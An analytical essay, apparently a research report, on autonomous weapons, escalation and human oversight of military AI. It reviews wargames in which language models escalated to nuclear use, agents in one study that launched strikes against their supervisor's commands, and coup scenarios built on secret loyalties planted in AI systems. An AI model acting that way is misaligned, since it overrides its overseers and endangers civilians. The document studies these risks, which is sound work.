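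The recovery began after the Chicago exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The comparison with war fails here because North and South have no exchange that can pause them both. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Low prices attract buyers, who push them back up, whereas an attack on an airfield doesn't bring in anyone with an interest in restoring calm. In one respect, the comparison exaggerates the danger, because programs can trade thousands of times a second, while drones have to fly to their targets and armies run out of them.

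Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a person who stopped a machine's error from spreading. On 26 September 1983, Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

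Petrov's kind of judgement would not have stopped the border war, because he recognised a false report and every report in the border incident was true. An officer in South who checked the report that North had destroyed the gun would have confirmed it. To end the exchange, someone needed the authority to leave a real attack unanswered, at least for a few minutes. Petrov's job was only to report, and others would have decided whether to launch. His is also a single case, famous because it ended well, so it is weak evidence of how often officers in his position would judge correctly. It does show what a person can add, since his doubt about the five missiles came from a general understanding of war and not from the satellite data.

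### Wargames with machine decision-makers

Researchers cannot stage a real crisis, so they use wargames to study how autonomous systems might escalate one. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND Corporation report, describes a game in which people played the United States, China and other states in a future confrontation in East Asia, with autonomous systems on both sides. Players switched their systems to autonomous mode to show resolve, and the systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. This was one game without real autonomous weapons, so it illustrates how such escalation could happen but cannot measure how often it would.

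Later researchers replaced the leaders with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model govern eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and a separate model described the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that all five tested models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated early in the game, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most models occasionally chose extreme violence.

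Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have behaved in similar ways. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models in 2025 and found that stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. Some of these simulated agents disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

In the most widely reported study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice before making its own.

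At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, a category that includes threats.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most depending on whether a game had a deadline. Without one, its median peak escalation was 175 on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, its median peak was 900 and it won six of eight games. An army that tested such a model only in crises without deadlines would greatly overestimate its restraint.

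### How much depends on the game

The 95% figure counts games in which a nuclear weapon was used at least once, and games averaged about 31 choices. If a model chose a nuclear strike 10% of the time, and each choice were independent, about 96% of games that long would include at least one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its actions. Even one nuclear strike is too many, but the 95% figure should not be read as the rate at which models chose them.

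The critique also objects to Payne's simulated accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming up to three steps more severe, and no accident could make an action milder. Accidents occurred 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne reports this but also treats those two wars as evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to wage all-out nuclear war. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other, both extreme steps but short of all-out war.

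The game's scoring also makes the absence of concessions weaker evidence about the models than it first appears. The side that chose the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession therefore moved closer to defeat and gained nothing in return, whereas real leaders who back down may save their cities from destruction. Payne's study had also not passed peer review when Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported on it.

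In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, report on a different game (League and Dawson, 2026). They let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even when the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts instead ordered that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the free choice of goals or of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. But their games suggest that the aim people set may matter as much as the model, which is a reason to examine a force's orders as closely as its software.

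*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8–22%. The models recommended either threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences between the two states' policies.

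The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In a crisis, the same model could therefore give different advice to two governments, or to one government that asked twice.

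A model's restraint can depend on the language it reasons in, a detail few generals would think to test. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. In a version where the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the instructions in English but told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language. Because the game made launching the winning move, these rates are not estimates of what a model would do in a real crisis.

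Simulations like these can show that a model's advice is unstable, or that a particular instruction makes it more aggressive. They cannot give the probability of a war, because nobody has data on how leaders behave during a nuclear exchange between two nuclear powers. Comparisons with people help only a little, because a simulated strike kills nobody, whether a person or a model orders it. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts and to language models. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'.

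Most of these studies also concern advisers and leaders, while the weapons in the border incident follow fixed rules. The experiments apply more directly if an army uses a language model to write those rules, revise them during a crisis or command the force itself.

### The case for automatic replies

Automatic retaliation may prevent wars by making a threat more believable. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from seizing an island and lose 30 if the defender retaliated. If the attacker thinks there is only a 25% chance that the defender's leaders will retaliate, the expected loss is 7.5, which is less than the gain, so the attack seems worthwhile. If retaliation is automatic, the attacker expects to lose 30 and does not attack. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because people have less control over them.

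This is a serious argument about deliberate attacks, but it has little bearing on the border incident, where nobody had decided to attack and so nobody could be deterred. Automatic retaliation also deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and an enemy who knows the exact rule can stay just below the threshold. A government would have to weigh the deliberate wars that automatic retaliation prevents against the accidental ones it makes more likely, and there is little evidence about how large either effect is.

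Another reply is that engineers can program restraint. This can work even if only one side does it. Suppose South answers every attack with 1.5 times the damage it suffered, but North answers with half. Each pair of counterattacks then multiplies the damage by 0.75, and after ten pairs it has fallen to about 6% of its starting level. Some evidence suggests that language models can also learn this kind of restraint. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple interventions to the wargame by Rivera and colleagues and substantially reduced escalation.

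An enemy can exploit restraint, however, by taking one village at a time and accepting the weak response to each attack. GPT-5.2 lost the games it played without a deadline partly because its opponents learned that it would hold back. Fixed limits are also more dependable than a general instruction to be moderate. Engineers can check that a drone never fires across a river, at least while its navigation works, but Touchent's results suggest that a model's own moderation can easily disappear.

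Defenders of autonomous forces also argue that losing drones provokes governments less than losing soldiers. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In a series of wargames, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

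More frequent losses could outweigh this effect if states shoot at drones more readily or send them on riskier missions. If losing a drone is one-fifth as likely to bring retaliation, but drones are lost ten times as often, retaliation becomes twice as common. Automatic weapons may also respond to a lost drone as they would to a lost crew, as happened in the border incident, where North's rule applied to any patrol. The argument is much stronger if a leader has time to notice that nobody has died before responding.

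### Soldiers who can refuse

An autonomous force may also endanger the people it is supposed to protect. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election normally needs officers to pass on orders, soldiers to occupy buildings and guards to hold prisoners. Any of them may refuse, and a president who expects them to refuse may never give the orders. If machines can do these jobs, the president needs far fewer people to cooperate.

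In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone involved in building the systems could give them a secret loyalty, so that they serve the official chain of command until the day of the coup. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan and carry out a coup. A secret loyalty is especially hard to guard against because the government that owns the force may not know about it.

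The more people a coup depends on, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to take part. Suppose it needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88%. With a single operator, it is 10%. Giving that operator a thousand drones with the same software does not raise the chance of refusal, because all of them will carry out the same valid order.

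The calculation makes human armies look like a better safeguard than they are. Plotters choose commanders they trust, soldiers watch what others do, and one refusal may change nothing. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, other commanders took their soldiers into the city, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. But when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Soldiers' power to refuse is an unreliable safeguard because they often obey, but a fully autonomous force would remove it altogether.

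A more difficult objection is that soldiers carry out coups as well as prevent them. Generals have overthrown many elected governments, and an autonomous force that obeyed only the lawful government could have stopped them. This is an advantage if the force can identify the lawful government. In practice, it would probably recognise a password, a digital key or a command centre, and anyone who seized it would command the force for as long as they kept it. They would not need to keep persuading thousands of soldiers that they were entitled to give orders, as a general leading a coup does today.

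### Building refusal into machines

Engineers could program an autonomous force to reject unlawful orders. Such a force might be more reliable than soldiers, who may give in to threats against their families or offers of promotion. Some orders are also easy to recognise, such as an order for a drone to fire inside the capital or attack the parliament building.

Many illegal orders would not look illegal, however. If the president declares an emergency and orders the force to clear armed terrorists from a square, a drone can check that the order came from the president's office. Judging whether the emergency is a pretext would be much harder, especially if the president also controls the information the drone receives. Soldiers can be deceived in the same way, but some of them may doubt the order because they have relatives in the square.

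Whoever controls software updates can also remove a machine's ability to refuse orders. A plotter would have to win over thousands of soldiers, but might need only a few engineers to change every drone overnight. A machine that can refuse orders may also reject orders it should obey. In the study by Xu and colleagues, agents launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. A force should therefore refuse an order to attack more readily than an order to stop.

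### Who should hold the controls

To prevent unintended escalation, someone must be able to follow the whole exchange and be allowed to hold fire. Having a person approve each shot may not be enough. South's gunner, North's drone operator and South's missile crew could each have approved a reply that seemed justified, and the war would still have begun, only more slowly.

A better rule would let weapons shoot down whatever enters the airspace they guard, but require a senior commander's approval before they strike anything on the other side's territory. Under that rule, the border incident would have paused after 20 seconds, with one drone lost. North's commander could have withdrawn the other patrols and waited for the leaders to talk. The drawback is that South's gun would have survived, and North would have responded more slowly to a real invasion. The rule also doesn't address how quickly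 a commander could decide.

None of this would stop a coup, because the commander who approves strikes may be one of the plotters. If an operator loyal to the president approves every shot while the force arrests the judges, a human is still in the loop. Protection against coups requires people who do not depend on the same leader. For instance, the force could be designed to operate inside the country only if the defence ministry, the parliament and a court all supplied a key. Separate commands could control different parts of it, and independent inspectors could examine the software and every update for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend audits and shared rather than exclusive access to powerful systems. A government could also keep enough human soldiers that no one could hold the country without them.

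These safeguards can conflict with those against escalation. Waiting for three institutions to approve a reply would be dangerous while missiles are in the air, so it makes more sense to require approval from several institutions for operations at home than for defence at the border. It is harder to decide who should be able to stop the force. In the border incident, it would help if one commander on each side could halt all of that side's forces at once. During a coup, the same power would let a single plotter switch off the forces defending the parliament. A government could reduce this risk by letting one commander halt attacks abroad but requiring several institutions to agree before anyone could switch off the defences at home.

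## Whether people can supervise weapons that act faster than they do

A commander who must approve strikes can prevent a war only if he has time to consider them and his answer reaches the weapons. Soldiers who object to close supervision doubt that either condition will be met, because people are slow and an enemy can jam the radio link that carries orders.

The objection that human operators are too slow is very strong for missile defence but fairly weak for attacks on vehicles. If an operator takes ten seconds to decide, a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres, which is more than the effective range of a gun like the Phalanx. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 140 metres in the same time, and a drone can follow it. The objection becomes stronger for vehicles if one person has to supervise so many drones that decisions queue up.

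Adding staff can shorten a queue, but it doesn't help when jamming blocks an operator's messages. She then has no influence over the weapon, however much time she has. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight. An operator still has some control over such an attack if she picked the target before the link failed.

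### Sixty drones and one operator

Suppose one operator must approve the actions of 60 drones, and each drone needs one decision every five minutes. She would have an average of five seconds for each decision.

If she needs exactly four seconds per decision, she is busy 80% of the time and seems to be coping. But decisions do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts on one:

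$$W = \frac{\rho s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

Here $s$ is the time she spends on each decision and $\rho$ is the fraction of time she is busy. When $s$ is 4 seconds and $\rho$ is 0.8, the average wait is 8 seconds. If she takes a little more care and spends 4.75 seconds on each decision, $\rho$ rises to 0.95 and the average wait rises to 45 seconds.

If she spends 20 seconds on each decision, the queue keeps growing. After ten minutes, the drones have requested 120 decisions and she has made 30. She will need another half an hour to reach the last of the remaining 90, and by then the truck in question may be in another valley. At 20 seconds per decision, one person can keep up with at most 15 drones, and fewer if requests come in bursts. For example, if a convoy triggers requests from 30 drones at once, she will need ten minutes to handle them.

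Engineers can reduce the load by having the software refer only doubtful cases to the operator. If it refers one in ten, she has 50 seconds for each. But recognition models can assign high confidence to wrong identifications, and the operator would never see those errors.

### What the OFFSET commanders could handle

The best field evidence on how many machines one person can direct comes from the last OFFSET trial, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with a plain yes. Two commanders took turns directing the robots from inside a building. They couldn't see the robots directly, but wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed a model of the mock town.

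The swarm's supervisors chose tactics without steering the robots, and software picked which robots to use. In Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm of 100 robots, study finds*, Adams compares this to a quarterback selecting a play and making small adjustments to it.

Over twelve shifts, the researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. They counted a score of 60 or more on a 100-point scale as overload. Only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, reached that level.

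Overload was much more common at difficult moments. On a day when important visitors came, the commander tried to get every robot moving at once, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to get simulated vehicles to respond. This is a bad sign for supervision under jamming, because the failing network made the commander's job harder while limiting what the commander could do. One commander recalled "flying blind" when giving orders because the robots' displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date.

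Choosing individual robots by hand was also hard work, and one commander called it error-prone. Approving each strike would require similar attention to individual machines. Adams and colleagues describe 14 tactics in about a minute as a very high number, while the operator of the 60 drones would have to make 12 decisions a minute throughout the battle.

The conditions favoured the commanders, who had both worked on the project for four years and had colleagues to change batteries and relay instructions. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over two hours, but only 74 in the first 35 minutes, and some of the later ones were simulated. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Visual work is probably a large part of the job, so the true overload rate could be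 higher.

For weapons, the most important simplification was that the robots recognised printed tags, which stood for civilians, hostile people and bombs. A correctly read tag left no doubt about what it represented. Adams and colleagues expect that less accurate recognition could increase the operator's workload. In earlier trials they had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the radio network had limited capacity. An operator would need such images to check a real target. The trial is therefore good evidence that one person can assign tasks to dozens of robots, but it did not test whether that person would notice a wrong target.

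### Accepting the machine's answer

An operator with enough time may still approve a mistake because she trusts the machine. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. The opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, responded to advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

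Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the advice's influence, because participants had no reason to switch when the advice agreed with them. If about half of the advice was wrong, it contradicted their first answers about half the time, however good those answers were. Participants therefore switched in up to 46% of the disagreements.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Harder images also made people switch more. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested had a smaller effect, less than two percentage points on average, though the effect was larger for people who already trusted AI. Telling operators how well a system did in trials may therefore make them check it less.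 The Insider's opinion article *Neither Pandora’s box nor a panacea* similarly warns that people tend to overestimate new military AI.

Giving way to advice is reasonable for someone who can hardly do the task alone. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. They were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the rates at which they gave way do not carry over to trained crews. The study gives some reason to train operators in how AI fails, because among participants who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI were better at telling good advice from bad.

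Trained crews have made fatal errors of the same kind. On 23 March 2003, the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the British inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats, not false alarms. On 2 April, another Patriot battery mistook an American Hornet fighter for a ballistic missile. By later accounts, an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired. The two accidents killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an army practice of using the automatic settings by default.

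A person approved the shot in the Tornado case. In the Hornet case, a person could have prevented the shot but misunderstood what the order would do. Neither crew had a quick, independent way to discover that the computer was wrong.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis. It finds that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. Efforts to reduce the bias can work, but accidents remain possible.

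Distrust of the machine can be just as deadly. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Telling crews to trust their computers less would not have prevented this. A second source of information, such as a clear comparison with the airliner's timetable and altitude, might have, and might also have exposed the computers' errors in 2003.

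### Twenty seconds per target

The most disputed recent example of hasty approval involves Lavender, a program used by the Israeli army, rather than an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 of them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, and dealt with dozens a day. The officers also said the army relied on the program even though a sample check had found it wrong in about 10% of cases.

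The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that it has no AI system for identifying terrorists, that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. This reply mainly describes the rules rather than what the officers said people did in practice, so it does not rule out reviews of 20 seconds, though no outsider has verified how long the reviews took.

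If the officer's account is accurate, the weapon's speed did not cause the haste. Fifty reviews of 20 seconds take about 17 minutes, and his superiors could have given him more time because reviewing a suspect's name did not require a decision within seconds. The check itself was also inadequate, since confirming that a target was male could not reveal whether the program had wrongly marked him.

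A similar dispute concerns the American campaign against Iran in 2026. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says that US forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) rejects the claim that people approved strikes in seconds without meaningful review, and argues that human judgement remained central.

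Rickli's figure of a thousand targets a day is not enough to show whether people can supervise systems this fast. It works out to one target every 86 seconds, which would be alarming if a single team reviewed them all, but a hundred reviewers working ten hours each could spend an hour on every target. An outsider would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, what information they had and how often they rejected one.

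### Approving what nobody understands

Even an hour may be too little if the reviewer can't tell what the system is trying to achieve. This argument comes from the neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026), in *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra basata*, the Italian version of an essay for MIT Technology Review. Maoz calls it an illusion that people can intervene in a war run with AI, because nobody fully understands how AI works inside. In his view, the debate about humans in the loop distracts from an "intention gap", which arises because people cannot see what a system's calculations are aimed at. The reasoning can be set out as follows:

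1. Approval protects people only if the person who gives it knows what he or she is approving.
2. Part of what someone approves is a plan, and the same strike can serve an acceptable plan or an unacceptable one.
3. Nobody can reliably read a plan from the calculations of a trained model.
4. A person who checks only the target therefore has not checked the plan.

Suppose a swarm has orders to stop supplies from crossing a town. It proposes to strike a fuel truck at a crossroads, and an operator confirms that the truck is military and that nobody is near it. The software chose this truck out of twenty because the wreck would block the road that ambulances use, and in its training simulations, enemies surrendered sooner when access to their hospitals was blocked. The operator could not discover this reason by examining the truck, even with an hour to do so.

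The argument is strong for software that plans, but much weaker for software that only recognises objects. A drone that compares camera images with a target profile has no plan that could be hidden from its operator. The operator can check whether it has found a truck by looking at the picture, even if nobody can explain how the software reached its answer. Commanders can't read their pilots' minds either, but they can question their pilots, who also share their general sense of what an order is for.

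*Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz, discusses an American strike on a school. A preliminary US military investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence that did not reflect the building's long-standing use as a school. Public satellite images would have shown a sports field next to it. The head of US Central Command has confirmed that staff used AI tools to process intelligence during the campaign. Whatever part those tools played, someone could have prevented the mistake by looking at a recent photograph, without understanding a machine's intentions.

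Measuring behaviour can also reveal some hidden plans. One strike on a truck at a crossroads looks innocent, but if 40 of 100 strikes block an ambulance route when only five would be expected to by chance, an analyst can find the pattern without inspecting the software. The operators who approved the strikes one by one would probably miss it. An army that can't see how its software works therefore has a reason to have someone review strikes as a group, separately from approving them.

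Making the software explain itself helps less than one might hope. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians diagnostic advice from a deliberately biased program, which reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the program also highlighted the parts of the image behind its answer, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. Clinicians do different work from drone operators, but those in the study did not have to make decisions under enemy fire.

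Earlier choices also shape what an operator sees. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on teams of people and drone swarms, points out that the interface has already filtered, combined and ranked the information. An operator cannot ask about a school that the display leaves out. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, likewise argue that increasingly autonomous systems change how people take part in decisions. ARI therefore treats opacity as a design problem rather than an operator's problem, since the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. If an army wants operators to see how old the intelligence behind each target is, it should demand this before it buys the system.

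### Four ways to keep control

An army can have a person approve each strike, let a person veto strikes, set limits before launch, or make the weapons stand down when they lose contact. Many systems could combine these controls, but each control fails in a different way.

| Form of oversight | Many fast decisions | Jamming | Errors it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each strike | Strikes wait or lapse | No strikes | Visible mistakes about a single target | Missed targets, more staff |
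| Veto | Unchecked strikes go ahead | Every strike goes ahead, unless silence counts as refusal | The mistakes a person notices in time | Constant attention |
| Limits on area, time and target type | No effect on the limits | Limits still hold if they don't need the link | Strikes in the wrong place, too late or on an excluded type of target | Targets outside the limits escape |
| Standing down when the link is lost | No help while the link works | Stops the attack | Anything that goes wrong after contact ends | The enemy can end the mission by jamming |

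If the operator does nothing, a strike that needs her approval does not happen, while a strike she can only veto goes ahead. Suppose each of the 60 drones carries twelve small bombs and proposes a strike every five minutes for an hour, and 5% of the proposals are wrong. The operator spends 20 seconds on each proposal she reviews and catches half of the wrong ones she sees. To keep the sums simple, assume she never stops a correct strike.

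| Arrangement | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 684 | 36 |
| One operator with a veto | 684 | 31.5 |
| One operator who must approve | 171 | 4.5 |
| Four operators who must approve | 684 | 18 |

The single operator catches 4.5 mistakes in either arrangement, because she can review only 180 of the 720 proposals. Requiring her approval also prevents 27 wrong strikes among the proposals she never reviews, but it blocks three-quarters of the correct ones. Four operators can review all 720 proposals, which avoids that loss and halves the errors. For slow targets such as trucks, the speed objection is therefore largely about paying for three more operators. Against a salvo of missiles, extra operators would not help, because even the first decision comes too late.

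Jamming makes a veto dangerous because the drone will attack if the operator's refusal doesn't reach it. An order that lapses unless someone keeps renewing it solves this problem, but the enemy can then stop attacks by jamming the renewals, so the veto loses some of its advantage over approval.

Limits set before launch don't depend on a communications link or on quick human reactions. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose relying more on this kind of direction. They argue that the usual demand for meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and leads people to micromanage them. In mission command, which many Western armies use with their soldiers, a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and lets subordinates choose the method. One such order could cover all 60 drones.

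Mission command works because subordinates understand the purpose well enough to notice when an order no longer serves it. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can satisfy several of mission command's principles only in some contexts. A lieutenant ordered to stop enemy trucks will hold fire when he sees families in them, even if no one mentioned families. A drone might not, so its commander also needs limits that hold even if the drone understands nothing.

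Such limits can reduce the danger considerably. Suppose one civilian vehicle an hour enters every ten square kilometres of a search area. A mission that covers 100 square kilometres for an hour will encounter about ten, while one that covers 20 square kilometres for 15 minutes will encounter an average of one every two flights. If enemy trucks are spread just as evenly, the smaller mission will also miss 95% of the trucks that the larger one would encounter. But if scouts know that most of the trucks use one road at dusk, the army can limit the mission to that road for 15 minutes at dusk and still encounter most of them. The number of targets missed because of a tight limit therefore depends mainly on how much the commander knows before launch.

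What a drone should do when it loses contact with its operator depends on how far the attack has gone. If the operator approved a particular truck ten seconds ago and the drone still has it in view, finishing the attack adds little risk. A drone that has not yet found a target should stop looking for one. Sending the drone home is not always safe, because the enemy can follow it to its crew. A one-way munition must come down somewhere harmless.

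A rule to stand down whenever the link breaks would also interrupt missions unnecessarily, because links fail even without enemy interference. The OFFSET robots lost contact whenever they entered a building, so they could not have searched indoors under such a rule. Waiting a minute for the link to return would reduce unnecessary stand-downs during brief interruptions. It would not help indoors, but an army could let the robots keep searching there while forbidding them to attack.

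### When a check protects people

An operator can refuse strikes regularly without making the remaining ones any safer. Let $e$ be the share of proposed strikes that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong strikes that the operator refuses and $f$ the share of correct strikes that she refuses. The share of approved strikes that are wrong is then:

$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 10% of proposed strikes are wrong. An operator who refuses half of the wrong proposals and 1% of the correct ones reduces the share of strikes that are wrong to about 5%. If she refuses 5% of both, the share stays at 10%. Fewer strikes take place, but refusing 5% of proposals at random would have the same effect. Her check protects people only to the extent that $c$, the share of wrong proposals she refuses, exceeds $f$, the share of correct ones she refuses.

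Armies could measure how well people supervise these weapons by planting false targets among realistic proposals in exercises, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fictional weapons. The central issue in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is whether the people who use such systems can exercise appropriate judgement. The share of false targets that operators catch would measure that judgement. The test should include the jamming, fatigue and pace of a real battle, since an operator who catches half of the false targets with 60 seconds for each may catch none with five seconds.

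An operator who approves targets needs information that the software lacks, and she also needs the freedom to refuse. If her commander counts strikes and questions every refusal, she may approve doubtful targets even when she has plenty of time.

Without these conditions, her approval mainly determines who gets the blame. Longo uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame lands on the operator nearest the system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. He adds that records and required confirmations may show control only on paper. An operator required to confirm every five seconds that she had verified a target would sign 720 statements an hour while verifying hardly any of the targets.

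The operator may come to believe the statements herself. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that American plans for using AI in war rest on unrealistic assumptions about how people will think alongside it. It warns that people who feel a gap between their beliefs and their actions can shift from coping with it honestly to coping dishonestly. An operator who believes she checks every strike, but doesn't have time to, could report that she is overloaded. She could also persuade herself that a glance counts as a check, which is easier and keeps the strikes going.

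An inquiry into a wrongful strike should therefore ask who decided how many drones the operator would supervise. She might have had 20 seconds for each decision with 15 drones, or a minute with five. The officer who assigned her 60 had weeks to consider the number, and had more influence than she did over how many errors got through.

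## What standards of human control states and companies apply

None of the best-known standards of human control limits how many drones one operator may supervise. They describe in general terms what people must be able to do and let armed forces set any numerical limits. Campaigners want "meaningful human control", US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the CCW talks produced "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An attack that satisfies one of these standards may fail another, even though their wording is similar.

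### Three standards

The British organisation Article 36 brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The phrase spread partly because its supporters did not have to agree on what "meaningful" meant. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact content in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
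- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must understand that he or she is morally responsible for its effects.

The "system" includes people as well as machines. An artillery shell cannot respond to anything once it is in the air. But an observer who sees a school bus approaching can tell the gun crew to stop firing, so the gun, crew and observer together may satisfy the tracking condition.

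Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. A machine would satisfy the tracking condition, even with nobody watching, if it held fire whenever its commander would have wanted it to. An operator who approves every strike without looking does nothing to help meet that condition. The account is less clear about whose reasons count when a commander and a government disagree, or how a tester would measure a weapon's response to moral reasons.

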